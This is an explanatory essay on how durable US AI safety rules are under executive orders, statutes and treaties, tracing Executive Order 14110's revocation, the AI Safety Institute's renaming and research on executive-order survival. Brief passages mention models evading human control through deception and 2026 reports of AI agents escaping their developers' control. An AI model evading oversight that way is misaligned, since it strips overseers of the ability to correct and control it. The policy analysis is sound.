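# Executive orders, statutes and treaties as vehicles for lasting AI safety rules

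## The legal instruments and the ways a rule can end

Governments can make safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in several legal forms, chiefly executive orders, statutes and treaties, and each form ends in its own way. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI. President Donald Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The revocation took one line, item (ggg) in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). That document cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, by Trump's count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Congress did not vote on any of these revocations.

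A statute or a treaty would probably have lasted longer, but that depends on what counts as lasting. It also depends on an oddity of American law, which often requires a different number of people to agree to end a rule than to make it.

### Six instruments, from the easiest to make to the hardest

A *voluntary commitment* is a promise by companies or states that no court can enforce as law. The company or government makes it alone and can drop it alone at any time. Such promises are common. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, collected more than 3,000 non-binding agreements between the United States and foreign partners, and concluded that this form increasingly overshadows binding agreements. Domestic AI policy also relies on texts without legal force. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance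 in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found on general-purpose AI were in binding law. The other 78 percent were a mixture of guidance, strategies and draft legislation, rather than company promises.

An *executive order* is a written directive from the US president to federal agencies. The president's power to issue one comes either from the Constitution or from a statute in which Congress has delegated it, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide. By custom, the White House budget office and the Justice Department review a draft first, but presidents have skipped that step without legal consequence. An order binds agencies and their staff, but it applies to companies only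 as far as existing law lets the president or an agency impose requirements on them.

Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws shows the limit of an executive order. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, points out that the president could tell the Justice Department to sue states and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considers onerous, but could not displace any state law by his own signature. Displacing state law, which lawyers call pre-emption, generally requires Congress or an agency using power that Congress gave it. An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but any later president can revoke it alone and at once.

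A *regulation* is a binding rule that an agency issues under power given to it by a statute. It can impose duties directly on companies and penalize those that don't comply. To issue or withdraw a regulation, the agency normally has to publish a draft, take public comments and give reasons that will stand up in court. A new president can therefore order an agency to begin withdrawing a regulation but cannot withdraw it personally. The Administrative Procedure Act imposes these steps on agencies but not on the president, and the Supreme Court has held that judges cannot directly review presidential acts under it.

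A *statute* is a law passed by a legislature. In the United States it needs majorities in the House of Representatives and the Senate plus the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber if the president vetoes it. Within constitutional limits, it can bind companies, agencies, state governments and the president. Nobody can end it alone, because it must be repealed through the same steps used to enact it. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023) traces this rule to two Supreme Court decisions.

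A *congressional-executive agreement* is a binding international agreement that the United States approves by ordinary legislation. It needs the same votes as a statute, plus a foreign government willing to sign. The agreement binds the United States towards its partners, but it affects companies mostly through the law that Congress passes to carry it out. Lawyers disagree about who can end one. In 2018 the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that Trump could leave the North American Free Trade Agreement without asking Congress, since the statute approving it did not forbid him to. Other lawyers replied that leaving would regulate foreign commerce, a power the Constitution gives to Congress. No court settled the question, because Trump negotiated a replacement and Congress approved it.

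A *treaty*, in US law, is a binding agreement between countries that the president ratifies after two thirds of the senators present have approved it. International lawyers use the word more loosely, for any binding international agreement. A treaty binds the whole country. Some provisions apply directly in American courts, while others have no effect there until Congress passes an implementing law. The Constitution has no provision for leaving treaties, and since the twentieth century presidents have usually withdrawn from them alone.

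Each of these instruments is harder to adopt than the one before, but the hardest to adopt are not the hardest to reverse. A treaty needs 67 Senate votes when every senator is present, and a president to bring it into force, but in current practice a president alone can end American membership. A statute needs fewer Senate votes, yet it is the one form that no single person can undo. If Congress has passed a statute to implement a treaty, that statute stays in force after the United States withdraws, unless its own text ties it to the treaty.

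### Seven ways a rule can end

A rule ends visibly when an order is revoked, a statute is repealed or a country withdraws from a treaty. A rule can also stop working without any change to its text.

| How the rule ends | Sign by which to recognise it | Is the text still in force? |
|---|---|---|
| Formal ending | A later order, statute or notice names the rule and cancels it | No |
| Amendment | The rule keeps its title, but a later text narrows its scope or duties | Yes, in altered form |
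| Delay | Legislators or officials move the starting date back before anyone has had to comply | Adopted, but not yet applying |
| Loss of funds or staff | The responsible office has no budget, or its posts stand empty | Yes |
| Non-enforcement | Officials know of breaches and open no cases | Yes |
| Expiry | A date in the rule's own text (a sunset clause) passes and nobody renews it | No |
| Technology outgrowing its terms | Companies comply in full, yet the systems that cause concern fall outside the definitions | Yes |

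The right-hand column shows why two measures should be kept separate. *Formal durability* is how long a rule stays legally in force. *Practical durability* is how long it keeps changing what companies and agencies do. In *The Quest for Durability*, a study of European climate policy, Jordan and Moore (2020) define a durable policy as one that both endures and remains influential. They examine the instrument, the goals behind it and the results separately. This helps with the row on amendment, which is the hardest to judge. A policy normally needs some adjustment to its instrument to stay on course, so a change in its goals is a better sign that the old rule has ended, even if its name survives.

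Richards gives an example of an order left without funding. In 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt ordered the creation of a Legal Examining Unit in the civil service. Congress has repeatedly barred the use of funds to establish one, and Richards lists spending laws from 1997 to 2009 that did so. An order can also fail to achieve its aim even when the president is determined. Barack Obama ordered the first step towards closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay in his first week in office, but it was still open in July 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024).

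Political scientists study the last row of the table as "policy drift". *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) argues that most American social programmes formally survived decades of attack but covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced, because those risks had changed. Hacker was responding to colleagues who thought the programmes were still more or less intact. He also claims that much of this drift was deliberate, because opponents who could not repeal a popular programme could weaken it by blocking every attempt to update it. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) gives simpler examples, such as a minimum wage that is not indexed to inflation, or an inspectorate that stays the same size while the population grows. The inspectorate is also short of staff, so a real case can fall under more than one row of the table.

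Many AI rules are exposed to drift because they depend on a number. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, as Schwab and colleagues note. This is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. If developers learned to get the same abilities from a tenth of the computation, models of the kind the legislators had in mind would fall below the threshold, even though no one had repealed, amended or disobeyed the law.

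A rule's effects can also outlast its text. In his order of 20 January 2025, Trump told two White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the orders he was revoking, and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate". He would not have needed to do this if revoking the orders had automatically undone the agencies' work.

### Why the gap between order and statute is an American one

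American presidents can repeatedly reverse one another's executive orders. In April 1992, President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reinstated the requirement in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in January 2009. Each reversal came within a month of the presidency changing parties.

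Congress, by contrast, poses little danger to an order. Richards cites an estimate that it has modified fewer than 4 percent of executive orders. Presidents can revoke orders they don't want without Congress, and they can veto a bill that would cancel an order they want to keep. Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. A rule made by order is therefore fairly safe until a president who disagrees with it takes office.

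A new president can revoke an executive order alone, but repealing a statute also takes votes in two chambers that voters elect separately, often at different times and with different majorities. Political scientists use the term *veto player* for anyone whose agreement a policy change requires. Repealing a statute normally requires three veto players to agree, and on a contested subject at least one of them will usually refuse.

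In a parliamentary system the government holds office because it commands a majority in the legislature. Where a single party has that majority, as is often the case in Britain, the ministers who would cancel a predecessor's directive also control the votes to repeal a predecessor's statute. Either change has close to one veto player, meaning an actor whose agreement is required. A statute keeps some advantage because repeal takes parliamentary time, public debate and the support of the government's own members, but a new government does not need its opponents' consent. Some parliamentary systems have more veto players, because a coalition partner can refuse to agree to repeal, and in a federal country so can a second chamber that represents the regions. A statute's protection depends on the number of independent actors who would have to agree to its repeal, which can be counted for any country.

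The obstacles that protect an American AI statute from repeal also keep its supporters from correcting it, which may be a serious drawback for AI. A single-party government in a parliamentary system can repeal or correct a law more easily. Galvin and Hacker report that drift is most likely where the parties are far apart, where many actors can block a bill, and where the law has no provision for updating itself. The first two conditions hold in Washington.

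### Saying what has to last

The first step in choosing a vehicle is therefore to write down which part of the rule has to last, and for how long. A rule usually combines a duty on companies (such as reporting serious accidents), an institution that receives the reports or tests the models, and a technical number that decides which models count. These parts fail in different ways. A duty can be repealed, or officials can stop enforcing it. It also tends to gain opponents faster than supporters, because a few firms bear the cost while the benefit is spread thinly over everyone. Jordan and Moore expect regulation to be less durable than pensions for this reason. An institution can lose its budget even if its legal basis remains in place.

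Jordan and Moore find no agreed minimum for how long a rule must survive to count as lasting, though researchers often use one electoral cycle. For an American executive order, the first handover to the other party is a better test, and it may come sooner or later than that. A duty to report accidents might have to hold for decades, and an institution has to keep its staff through several such handovers to build up any expertise. But somebody must have the power to change the technical number within months. If a drafter makes it as hard to change as the duty itself, the rule's effect will drift as the technology changes.

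## The 2023 executive order and what its revocation ended

Executive Order 14110 contained all three of these parts: a duty on companies to report, tasks for several institutions, and a technical threshold that determined which models the duty covered. Some of what agencies produced under the order is still in use and some never took legal effect, so the case is a good guide to how much a revocation removes.

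### What the order required, and on what legal powers

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and most of those pages contain instructions to federal agencies. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, classes the order as applying mainly to government rather than to the private sector. The order's instructions did not cover independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which it only encouraged to take part.

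Two parts of the order did reach companies, and Biden needed an older statute for each. For AI developers he used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. The company would have to describe its training runs and the security around them, and say who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) and how it protected them. It would also have to hand over the results of its red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to bring out dangerous behaviour. Anyone acquiring a very large computing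 cluster would have to report its location and computing power.

Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. For clusters, the threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The order told Commerce to update these conditions regularly, so an official could have changed the thresholds as the technology changed, without a new order or a vote. The weak point was the order's statutory basis, the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, argued that the Act exists to boost production and stockpile tangible goods, and that Biden had stretched it by using it to collect information.

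The duty on cloud providers rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. Biden relied on the emergency that Obama had declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity, rather than declaring a new one, and sent Congress the notice that the Act requires (US House of Representatives, *House Document 118-75*, 2023). The order directed Commerce to propose regulations that would require American cloud companies to report whenever a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help in cyberattacks, and to name the customer. The companies would also have to pass on the same details from foreign resellers of their services. These duties would not bind the companies while the regulations were only proposed.

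The rest of the safety chapter consisted mostly of guidance, assessments and plans. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, got 270 days to write guidelines on generative AI and on red-team testing. The Energy Department had to build tools for checking whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Agencies overseeing critical infrastructure had to assess the risks of AI in their sectors every year. One measure used research funding to put pressure on the private sector. The White House science office would write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and agencies that fund life-science research would require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it.

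### How far the agencies got

In January 2024, at the 90-day mark, the White House announced that agencies had met every deadline due by then, some of them early, as Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024) reported. This was the administration's assessment of its own work. The action that matters for judging the revocation is that Commerce had already used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report, especially on safety tests, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

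Yet in September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that appears to create the same duty. Companies would notify the Bureau every quarter of training runs and clusters above the thresholds. According to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), companies with nothing to report would also have to confirm this every quarter.

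The two announcements are probably consistent. The Bureau's existing regulations for surveying industry let it demand answers from particular companies, but it needed a new regulation to impose a standing duty on everyone above the threshold. Its proposal would have amended the existing regulations to add that duty. So in January 2025 some reporting was compulsory, but no permanent rule required it.

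### Revocation in two steps

Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's order; law firms' notes disagree about the number, but a later White House order confirms it. Besides requiring a general review of work done under the cancelled orders, it gave the National Security Advisor 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind (Federal Register, 2025). On the same day, Trump froze rule-making across the government. According to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer from the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the freeze stopped agencies from proposing new rules or finishing pending ones until the new administration had reviewed them.

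Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which dealt specifically with AI. The order (Federal Register, 2025) required his science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and his National Security Advisor to review all policies, directives, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under Biden's order, and to identify any that might conflict with a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so where the law did not let them act immediately. In the meantime they had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed, which could end a rule's practical effect before agencies formally withdrew it.

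The order also gave the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to revise two memos on the government's use of AI, and asked for a national AI action plan within 180 days.

### What became of each output

| Output | Legal basis | Stage in January 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty on AI developers | Defense Production Act | Some compulsory reports since January 2024; regulation proposed in September 2024 | The regulation never became final |
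| Reporting duty on cloud providers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Regulation proposed in January 2024 | Caught by the January 2025 freeze while still a proposal |
| OMB memos on government use and purchase of AI | The order, plus statutes of 2020 and 2022 | In force | OMB replaced both in April 2025 and kept some of the same risk checks |
| National security memorandum on AI | The president's own authority over security agencies | In force since October 2024 | Not among the 78 cancelled items; under review from January 2025 |
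| NIST generative AI profile | NIST's general power to publish voluntary guidance | Published in July 2024 | The revocation did not withdraw it; the July 2025 action plan asked NIST to revise the framework it supplements |
| Research-computing pilot | The order's instruction to the National Science Foundation, under its existing powers | Running, with an end planned for January 2026 | The action plan backed a lasting version; a bill to create one was stuck in committee in early 2026 |
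| AI Safety Institute | The Commerce Department's existing powers | Operating, with testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Renamed in June 2025 and again in 2026; still at work in November 2026 without a permanent head |

An explainer by Americans for Responsible Innovation sorted the order's outputs into finished projects, guidelines, programmes and regulations, and expected only the finished projects to be fairly safe. This was a good guess about the regulations but a little too pessimistic about the programmes, since both the computing pilot and the institute kept political support. A finished document such as the NIST profile, which helps companies manage the risks of generative AI, needs hardly any political support, because companies can keep using it for as long as they find it helpful, even without the order.

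The 2020 and 2022 statutes require OMB to give agencies guidance on AI, so it could not cancel the Biden-era memos without replacing them. The April 2025 memos replaced the categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI with a single category, "high-impact" AI. Agencies still had to test such systems before use, assess their effects and appoint a chief AI officer. By the test of goals and instruments described earlier, this is closer to an amendment than to an ending, even though Executive Order 14179 had singled out the memos by number.

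Biden's order called for the national security memorandum, but he signed it as a separate directive, so revoking the order left the memorandum in force. Much of its guidance relied on work by the AI Safety Institute, however, so how well it lasted in practice depended on what happened at the institute.

### Why the AI Safety Institute survived

Commerce set up the institute inside NIST under powers the department already had, though many people thought Biden's order had created it because the administration announced it one day after he signed. The institute helped carry out the order's instructions on guidelines and standards, but its existence did not depend on the order, so its staff could keep working after the revocation until someone told Commerce to change course.

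The revocation did not close the institute, but Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, could have closed it without a vote in Congress because his predecessor had opened it without one. He probably kept it because the companies whose models it tested wanted it. Americans for Responsible Innovation and a technology trade association had led a coalition of more than 45 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, that asked Congress to give the institute a basis in statute. The group has an interest in making its campaign look influential, but the companies' membership suggests that they valued the institute. It offered them technical help and a single point of contact in government, and it could not fine them or block a release.

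Members of both parties also sponsored bills on the institute. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported in early 2026 that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was preparing a new bill to make the institute permanent. Obernolte called it "unhealthy" for every administration to create a new agency for the same work. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that writing the institute into law was important, though he wanted it to concentrate on standards.

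### What changed when the institute became CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). People immediately disagreed about how much the change mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote that the institute kept the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw its priorities shifting from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition.

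The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which sets out the new mandate, gives some support to both readings. CAISI would still sign voluntary agreements with developers, test their models and help write voluntary standards, so MacKenzie's reading holds up well on the daily work of testing. Lutnick said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", though the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

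The subjects of the tests did change. CAISI's mandate is to focus on "demonstrable risks", and its examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Biden's order had included the evasion of human control through deception alongside weapons and cyberattacks in its definition of a dangerous model. The 2025 list of examples omits this and mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in foreign adversaries' AI systems. CAISI also gained two tasks that have little to do with safety: assessing the state of international AI competition, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Carvao therefore has the stronger case on priorities, although the words "such as" before the examples leave officials room to study loss of control.

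CAISI's testing expanded for a while under the president who had revoked the order the institute once served, and the number of developers with agreements grew from two to five. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that included tests before release. CAISI also kept the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic but renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

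By the autumn CAISI's position looked worse. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that it had a budget of $10 million a year, no permanent leader and a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In April the Commerce Department had hired and fired a director within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The center had stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

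Control of the center was also moving to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior officials to the White House because of trouble coordinating with Commerce. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers hope the change will bring the center more influence and money, while critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. No statute fixes the center's place in government or requires it to publish, so the change did not require amending a law.

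### The British institute, without a revocation

The British government changed the name and mandate of a similar body without revoking anything. The Conservative government launched the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, also without a statute. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election, and on 14 February 2025 the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

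The technology news site eWeek called the new mandate a significant departure, noting that the institute had promised at its launch to explore all the risks, including social harms. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse. In the same statement, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications.

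The American and British governments both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes within four months of each other and turned towards national security, but only the United States had just revoked an executive order. This makes it hard to blame the American institute's narrower mandate on the revocation, and a change in political fashion is at least as likely a cause. The institutes differ more in funding, with the Associated Press putting the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. Neither institute had a statute to protect it, but the British one had much more money to hire and keep experts.

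### Whether the revocation mattered

Americans for Responsible Innovation judged in January 2025 that the immediate impact of the revocation was limited, and for companies this was largely true. Neither reporting regulation was final, so neither had yet imposed requirements on developers or cloud providers. The guidelines were voluntary, and the institute had a legal basis separate from the order.

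The argument is weaker for the reports that Commerce had already compelled. The Defense Production Act remained law, and officials could in principle have kept demanding answers under it. But Biden's order had told Commerce to collect this information "on an ongoing basis", and after 20 January it had no presidential instruction to do so. The revocation left finished government reports in place but ended the requirement for recurring work, such as annual assessments of AI risks to power grids and water systems. Counting only binding duties on companies leaves out these losses, along with duties that depend on grant money, such as the rule on buying synthetic DNA. In May 2025 Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework behind that rule.

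These measures could not survive a change of president while they were unfinished, and the formal revocation was only one of several ways that change affected them. The freeze on rule-making would have stopped both reporting regulations even if Biden's order had remained in force. A Commerce Secretary who disliked compulsory reporting could also have let it lapse without any announcement.

The effect of the revocation became clearer in 2026, when the federal government was relying on voluntary agreements for information about the most advanced models as reports of AI agents escaping their developers' control accumulated. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing these models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing",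 and the Associated Press noted in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor them. A standing reporting requirement would have entitled officials to the companies' test results, if it had survived a legal challenge to its use of the Defense Production Act.

Timing may have mattered more than the revocation. Commerce proposed the cloud regulation in January 2024, almost a year before the handover, but never issued a final version. If the regulation had taken effect in 2024, the freeze would not have applied to it. The new administration would normally have had to complete the full withdrawal procedure to repeal it, and in the meantime cloud providers would have been legally required to report unless Commerce lawfully exempted them.

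## Why some executive orders outlast the president who signed them

Biden's AI order lasted less than fifteen months, which is unusually short. About 74 percent of the non-ceremonial executive orders issued between 1937 and January 2021 have never been revoked by a president. Part of the explanation is that nobody cares enough about most of them to revoke them. It is harder to explain why some orders, or at least their effects, survive a successor who wants them gone.

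### Which political conditions predict revocation

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment, to executive orders from 1937 to 2013. Many orders were still in force when the data ended, so nobody knew how long they would last. Averaging only the orders that had ended, or treating 2013 as the year the rest ended, would make orders look shorter-lived than they are. Survival analysis avoids this by calculating the *hazard rate*, the share of orders still in force that end in each year. An order still in force in 2013 counts for every year it had survived and then leaves the calculation.

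Thrower's data have one row for each order in each year. Her model, known as a Cox proportional hazards model, splits the hazard into two parts:

h(t) = h<sub>0</sub>(t) × exp(b<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + …)

The term h<sub>0</sub>(t) is a baseline that depends only on the order's age. Each x describes the order or the year, such as whether the president faced a hostile Congress, and each b measures how much that condition matters. A positive b raises the hazard, and a b of 0.7 would roughly double it, because e<sup>0.7</sup> is about 2. Some x's are fixed on the day of signing, while others change with whoever holds power, so the model can be used to distinguish an order that was vulnerable from the start from one that later met a hostile president.

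Thrower found that presidents were more likely to revoke an order if they were ideologically far from the president who had signed it. Orders lasted longer if they were signed under an opposing Congress, cited a statute passed within the previous year, or concerned foreign policy. She argues that a president who expects an opposing Congress to cut budgets or block nominees will write a more moderate order, which later presidents have less reason to revoke. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower also attributes the durability of such orders to their higher quality and the wider agreement behind them. She cites preliminary evidence from the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige that longer deliberation among agencies also helps orders last.

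Whether an order survives also depends on the sitting president's political position. *Between Two Fires* (Thrower, 2023) tracks 2,951 orders issued between 1955 and 2013, of which presidents revoked 972 and substantially amended 330. On average, an order had a 1.1 percent chance of being revoked in a given year. The odds of revocation were 86 percent lower when the other party controlled Congress than when the president's own party did, and unpopular presidents also revoked less. When Congress was united enough to retaliate, presidents tended to amend orders instead, since smaller changes provoke less opposition.

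By these measures, Biden's AI order had mixed prospects. Republicans held the House when he signed it, which should have helped it survive. But the duties it placed on companies relied on old statutes, and his successor was a Republican whose party controlled both chambers.

Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts* (2024), rechecked Thrower's data and found, among other errors, 65 revocations credited to the wrong president because the presidency had changed hands during the year. Correcting the errors made little difference to the results. But when they added or removed control variables, such as inflation or the president's approval rating, most of the main effects changed size and some changed direction. The effect of disagreement between the two presidents held up best, so a drafter can rely on it more than on the effect of Congress.

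A single order also distorts the data. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12553 revoked more than 360 earlier orders, about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's original dataset. The White House described them as "obsolete or inactive". Reagan was promoting deregulation, and the record number got him press coverage, but hardly any policy changed. A survival model counts each revocation as a separate decision to reject a predecessor's policy. Thrower's main effects weaken when she leaves the order out.

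Trump's mass revocations of 2025 will cause the same statistical problem for future researchers, though they were not routine cleanup. According to Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*, many of the items that Order 14236 cancelled dealt with climate change, clean energy and environmental policy, which Biden had made national priorities.

### Orders whose effects a successor cannot take back

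Partly because of these problems, Lowande and Poznansky dropped the survival model and asked a simpler question, whether a president revoked each order during the next full presidential term. That usually means within one to seven years of signing, so it leaves out most of the cleanup of old orders that happens decades later. They also extended the data to nearly 6,500 orders and excluded ceremonial ones, such as those creating medals.

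The average chance of revocation in the next term was 11 percent. It rose by about 4.5 percentage points if the next president came from the other party, and by about 3 points if the order was issued when one party held both the presidency and Congress. Thrower's yearly figure of 1.1 percent would add up to only about 4 percent over a four-year term. The two datasets cover different periods, but the gap suggests that most of an order's risk of revocation comes early.

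Lowande and Poznansky were mainly interested in what an order does. They argue that some orders have *irreversible outcomes*, meaning results that a later president cannot undo or could undo only at a much higher cost. An order counts as irreversible under their rules if it does at least one of these things:

- releases something the government cannot get back, as when it sells land or declassifies a document
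- physically moves or alters property, as in military construction
- assigns property or personnel to a particular purpose, such as reserving land for wildlife or deploying troops

An order that sets up an advisory commission or asks for recommendations doesn't count as irreversible, even if the recommendations later lead to something permanent. The two researchers classified 63 percent of the orders automatically, by searching their titles for certain phrases. They classified orders with "blocking property" in the title as irreversible, for example, and those with "task force" as reversible. They read the remaining orders without knowing who had signed them or when. In a trial sample of 200 orders, they agreed on 89 percent.

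About 41 percent of all orders were classed as irreversible. Presidents revoked 21 percent of these, compared with 30 percent of the others. After accounting for political conditions, Lowande and Poznansky found that irreversible orders were 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked in the next term, a larger effect than that of an opposing successor. A change of party seemed to make revocation more likely mainly for reversible orders, but the difference between the two groups was too uncertain to establish this.

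The classification is rough, because it records what an order was meant to do, not what happened afterwards. It also puts economic sanctions and pay rises in the irreversible group, although a president can lift sanctions quite easily. A low revocation rate is also weak evidence that an order still matters. Once the government has sold a building, for example, a later president has nothing to gain by revoking the order to sell it.

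The case studies are more useful here because they cover the orders' results as well as their text. Since 1997 the Defense Department has given local police forces surplus military equipment worth more than $7.4 billion. After photographs in 2014 showed police in Ferguson, Missouri, with such equipment, Obama signed Executive Order 13688. It recalled tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers, bayonets and some camouflage clothing, and barred the distribution of .50 calibre weapons. Police forces returned the recalled items within six months.

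Trump revoked Obama's order in 2017, but this had no practical effect on what the police received. The Defense Department had already scrapped most of the returned equipment, because the army couldn't use it and storing it was expensive. In Michigan, the National Guard destroyed the old armoured vehicles in target practice. Police forces would also have had to pay for shipping a second time, knowing that the next president might recall everything again. Police received no .50 calibre weapons either, although Trump had made them available. Obama's order was formally in force for about two years, but its practical effects lasted considerably longer.

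Irreversible outcomes can also block a president's reforms. Obama's failure to close the Guantánamo Bay detention facility is usually blamed on Congress, which barred the use of funds to move detainees to the United States. Lowande and Poznansky add that the Bush administration had not expected to put most detainees on trial, so it had gathered little evidence that would stand up in court. Some of its evidence came from coercive interrogation. Even with a new policy, Obama couldn't go back and collect the evidence properly.

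### Whether weak groups explain weak orders

Foster, in *Persistent unilateral action* (2024), argues that a *selection effect* may explain much of why orders are reversed more often than statutes. A group with enough political power gets a statute from Congress, and the same power later protects the statute. A weaker group has to settle for an order from a friendly president and cannot defend it when an opposing president arrives. Orders would then be reversed more often than statutes even if both were equally easy to reverse.

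Foster sets this out in a two-stage mathematical model. Policy is a point on a line, with the existing policy at zero. A left-leaning group, L, wants to move policy left, into negative numbers, and a right-leaning group, R, wants to move it right.

In the first stage, a left-leaning president faces a right-leaning Congress. Each group spends its whole budget on influencing the politicians, which shifts the policy they prefer. Congress can move policy any distance, but the president acting alone can move it only a limited distance, d, because existing law allows no more. If L outspends R by enough, Congress comes to favour a change bigger than d and passes a statute. Otherwise Congress does nothing, and the president normally moves policy as far as the limit. L gets its statute when:

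α<sub>L</sub> > α<sub>R</sub> + c + d

Here α<sub>L</sub> and α<sub>R</sub> are the two groups' starting budgets, and c is how far to the right Congress begins.

In the second stage, right-leaning politicians control both the presidency and Congress. They can reverse a statute as easily as an order, and this assumption is what separates the selection effect from any legal protection. The groups spend again, but the policy from the first stage has changed their budgets. A move to the left makes L richer and R poorer, by an amount that depends on a number β. This is *policy feedback*, in which a policy already in force creates groups with the power and motive to defend it. In the simplest version of the model, a policy that began as an order at the president's limit ends up at:

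x<sub>2</sub> = c + α<sub>R</sub> − α<sub>L</sub> − 2βd

Foster says a policy persists if this point is further left than the original order. This standard is demanding because the group has to gain more ground under a hostile government.

Foster illustrates the model with c = 1, d = 0.5 and α<sub>R</sub> = 2, so L needs a budget above 3.5 to get a statute. If L has only 2, the president signs an order that moves policy to −0.5. Without feedback, policy swings back to 1 in the second stage, further right than where it began. If β is 2, policy instead moves on to −1 and the order persists. A group that starts with a budget of 4 gets a statute immediately, and with any positive feedback that statute also persists.

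| | The group starts weak | The group starts strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak feedback** | An order that a successor reverses (the Mexico City policy) | A statute that persists |
| **Strong feedback** | An order that persists (federal cannabis enforcement) | A statute that persists |

The Mexico City policy bars foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion from receiving American aid. Reagan introduced it, Clinton cancelled it, George W. Bush restored it, Obama cancelled it, Trump restored and expanded it, and Biden cancelled it. The policy presumably affected clinics and patients abroad whenever it was in force, but it did little to change the balance of power between the two sides in Washington, so each president was as free to reverse it as the one before.

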